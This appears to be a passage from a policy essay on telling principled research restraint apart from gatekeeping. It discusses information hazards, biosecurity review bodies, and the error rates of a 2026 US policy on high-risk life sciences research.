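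The patent doesn't discredit the safety concerns, which began three years before Stanford filed it. Stanford's biochemists also had reservations about the patent. Stanford argued that owning the technique would help it enforce safe use, but Yi finds little evidence that it did. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new safety rules in the race to clone insulin. The halt was a reasonable response to a specific danger, but the people who designed it paid too little attention to who would lose by it and who might profit.

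### How people could misuse the questions

An objector could turn these questions into another obstacle by demanding an answer to each one, and then more evidence for every answer. To prevent this, the person asking for restraint should answer first, since they want somebody else to stop. The amount of checking should also depend on the possible harm, so someone who wants to criticise a funder shouldn't have to go through a process designed for flu experiments.

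A reckless person could misuse the questions in the opposite way, by calling every objection gatekeeping. That accusation has the same weakness as a bare warning about the curse, because anyone can make it without knowing anything about the plan. If an objector refuses to name a harm, the author can discount his objection, but she still has to correct her own estimate for the chance that she is too optimistic. She should be able to name someone she consulted who might have said no, and say what would have made her stop. Leahy could do both, because he had publicly invited people to change his mind.

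### Dangers that nobody can name in public

Asking an objector to name a specific harm doesn't work when describing the harm would help someone cause it. Cremer and Kemp may be right that effective altruists call too many things information hazards, but some information is hazardous, as in the example of the airborne HIV variant. The best solution is to let a trusted third party examine both the plan and the secret objection. Bostrom and colleagues give an early example from the 2000s. After journals published two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such dangers and get outside advice.

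The United States also has the advisory board that considered the bird flu papers. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* describes a board of up to 25 voting members, with expertise ranging from microbiology to law enforcement and scientific publishing. It takes up questions at the government's request, so a researcher can't simply turn to it for a second opinion. Gold Eagle, described in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, is closer to a standing service. It is a voluntary American clearing house that checks reports of software flaws found by AI, removes duplicates and helps coordinate repairs.

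The most ambitious attempt is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026. It bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a germ spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. For work that might fall under the ban, the researcher and a panel at her institution must assess the risks and benefits. A single review body then advises the funding agency, within 90 days where practicable.

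Law enforcement and intelligence agencies can brief this body on secret information. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish a yearly report on its recommendations that leaves out sensitive details. An agency's leaders can request a 30-day review for an emergency or for national security. These are good answers to several of the questions, and much better than the NSA's unexplained secrecy orders.

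Its independence is less certain. The policy calls it an independent third party, but the funding agencies set it up and officials sit on it. Its role is also only advisory. GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, describes two bills from March 2025 that would instead create an independent board with the power to approve funding.

The penalties also favour reporting. A researcher who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, while one who reports a harmless study mainly loses time. The review body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a study is safe. Researchers therefore have good reason to report too much, which will slow the review of dangerous studies.

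A good project must satisfy the researcher, her institution's panel, the review body and the funding agency. If each could stop it and made the usual independent errors, a project worth +1 would survive only half the time. In practice they will share information, so their errors will overlap and more good projects should survive.

The policy also provides no appeal, though one would be useful. If the review body makes the usual errors, it wrongly rejects 16% of projects worth +1. If rejected applicants could ask a second, equally accurate body to decide afresh, only 2.5% of these good projects would be rejected. But the share of projects worth −1 that are approved would rise from 16% to 29%, because an applicant would need approval from only one body. If the second body instead averaged its own estimate with the first one's, about 5% of the good projects would be rejected and about 19% of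 the harmful ones would be approved. An appeal panel should therefore see the original reasons and give them weight.

The policy also sets no firm end date for existing suspensions. They stay in force until agencies have issued guidance and the new review system exists, so researchers have to keep waiting if the government misses its deadlines. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported in September that this affected 40 projects suspended in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules for dangerous research, said the policy could be too loose or too strict. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said that investing in safe facilities and training would be better than risking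 a ban on research that helps to detect and treat disease.

A small field needs only a simple procedure to tell principled restraint from gatekeeping. When the Long-Term Future Fund turned down applicants over dangers it wouldn't describe, it could have let an outsider both sides trusted read the confidential objections. The outsider could then have told each applicant whether the danger was specific, whether more than one person had identified it independently, and when they could reasonably apply again.
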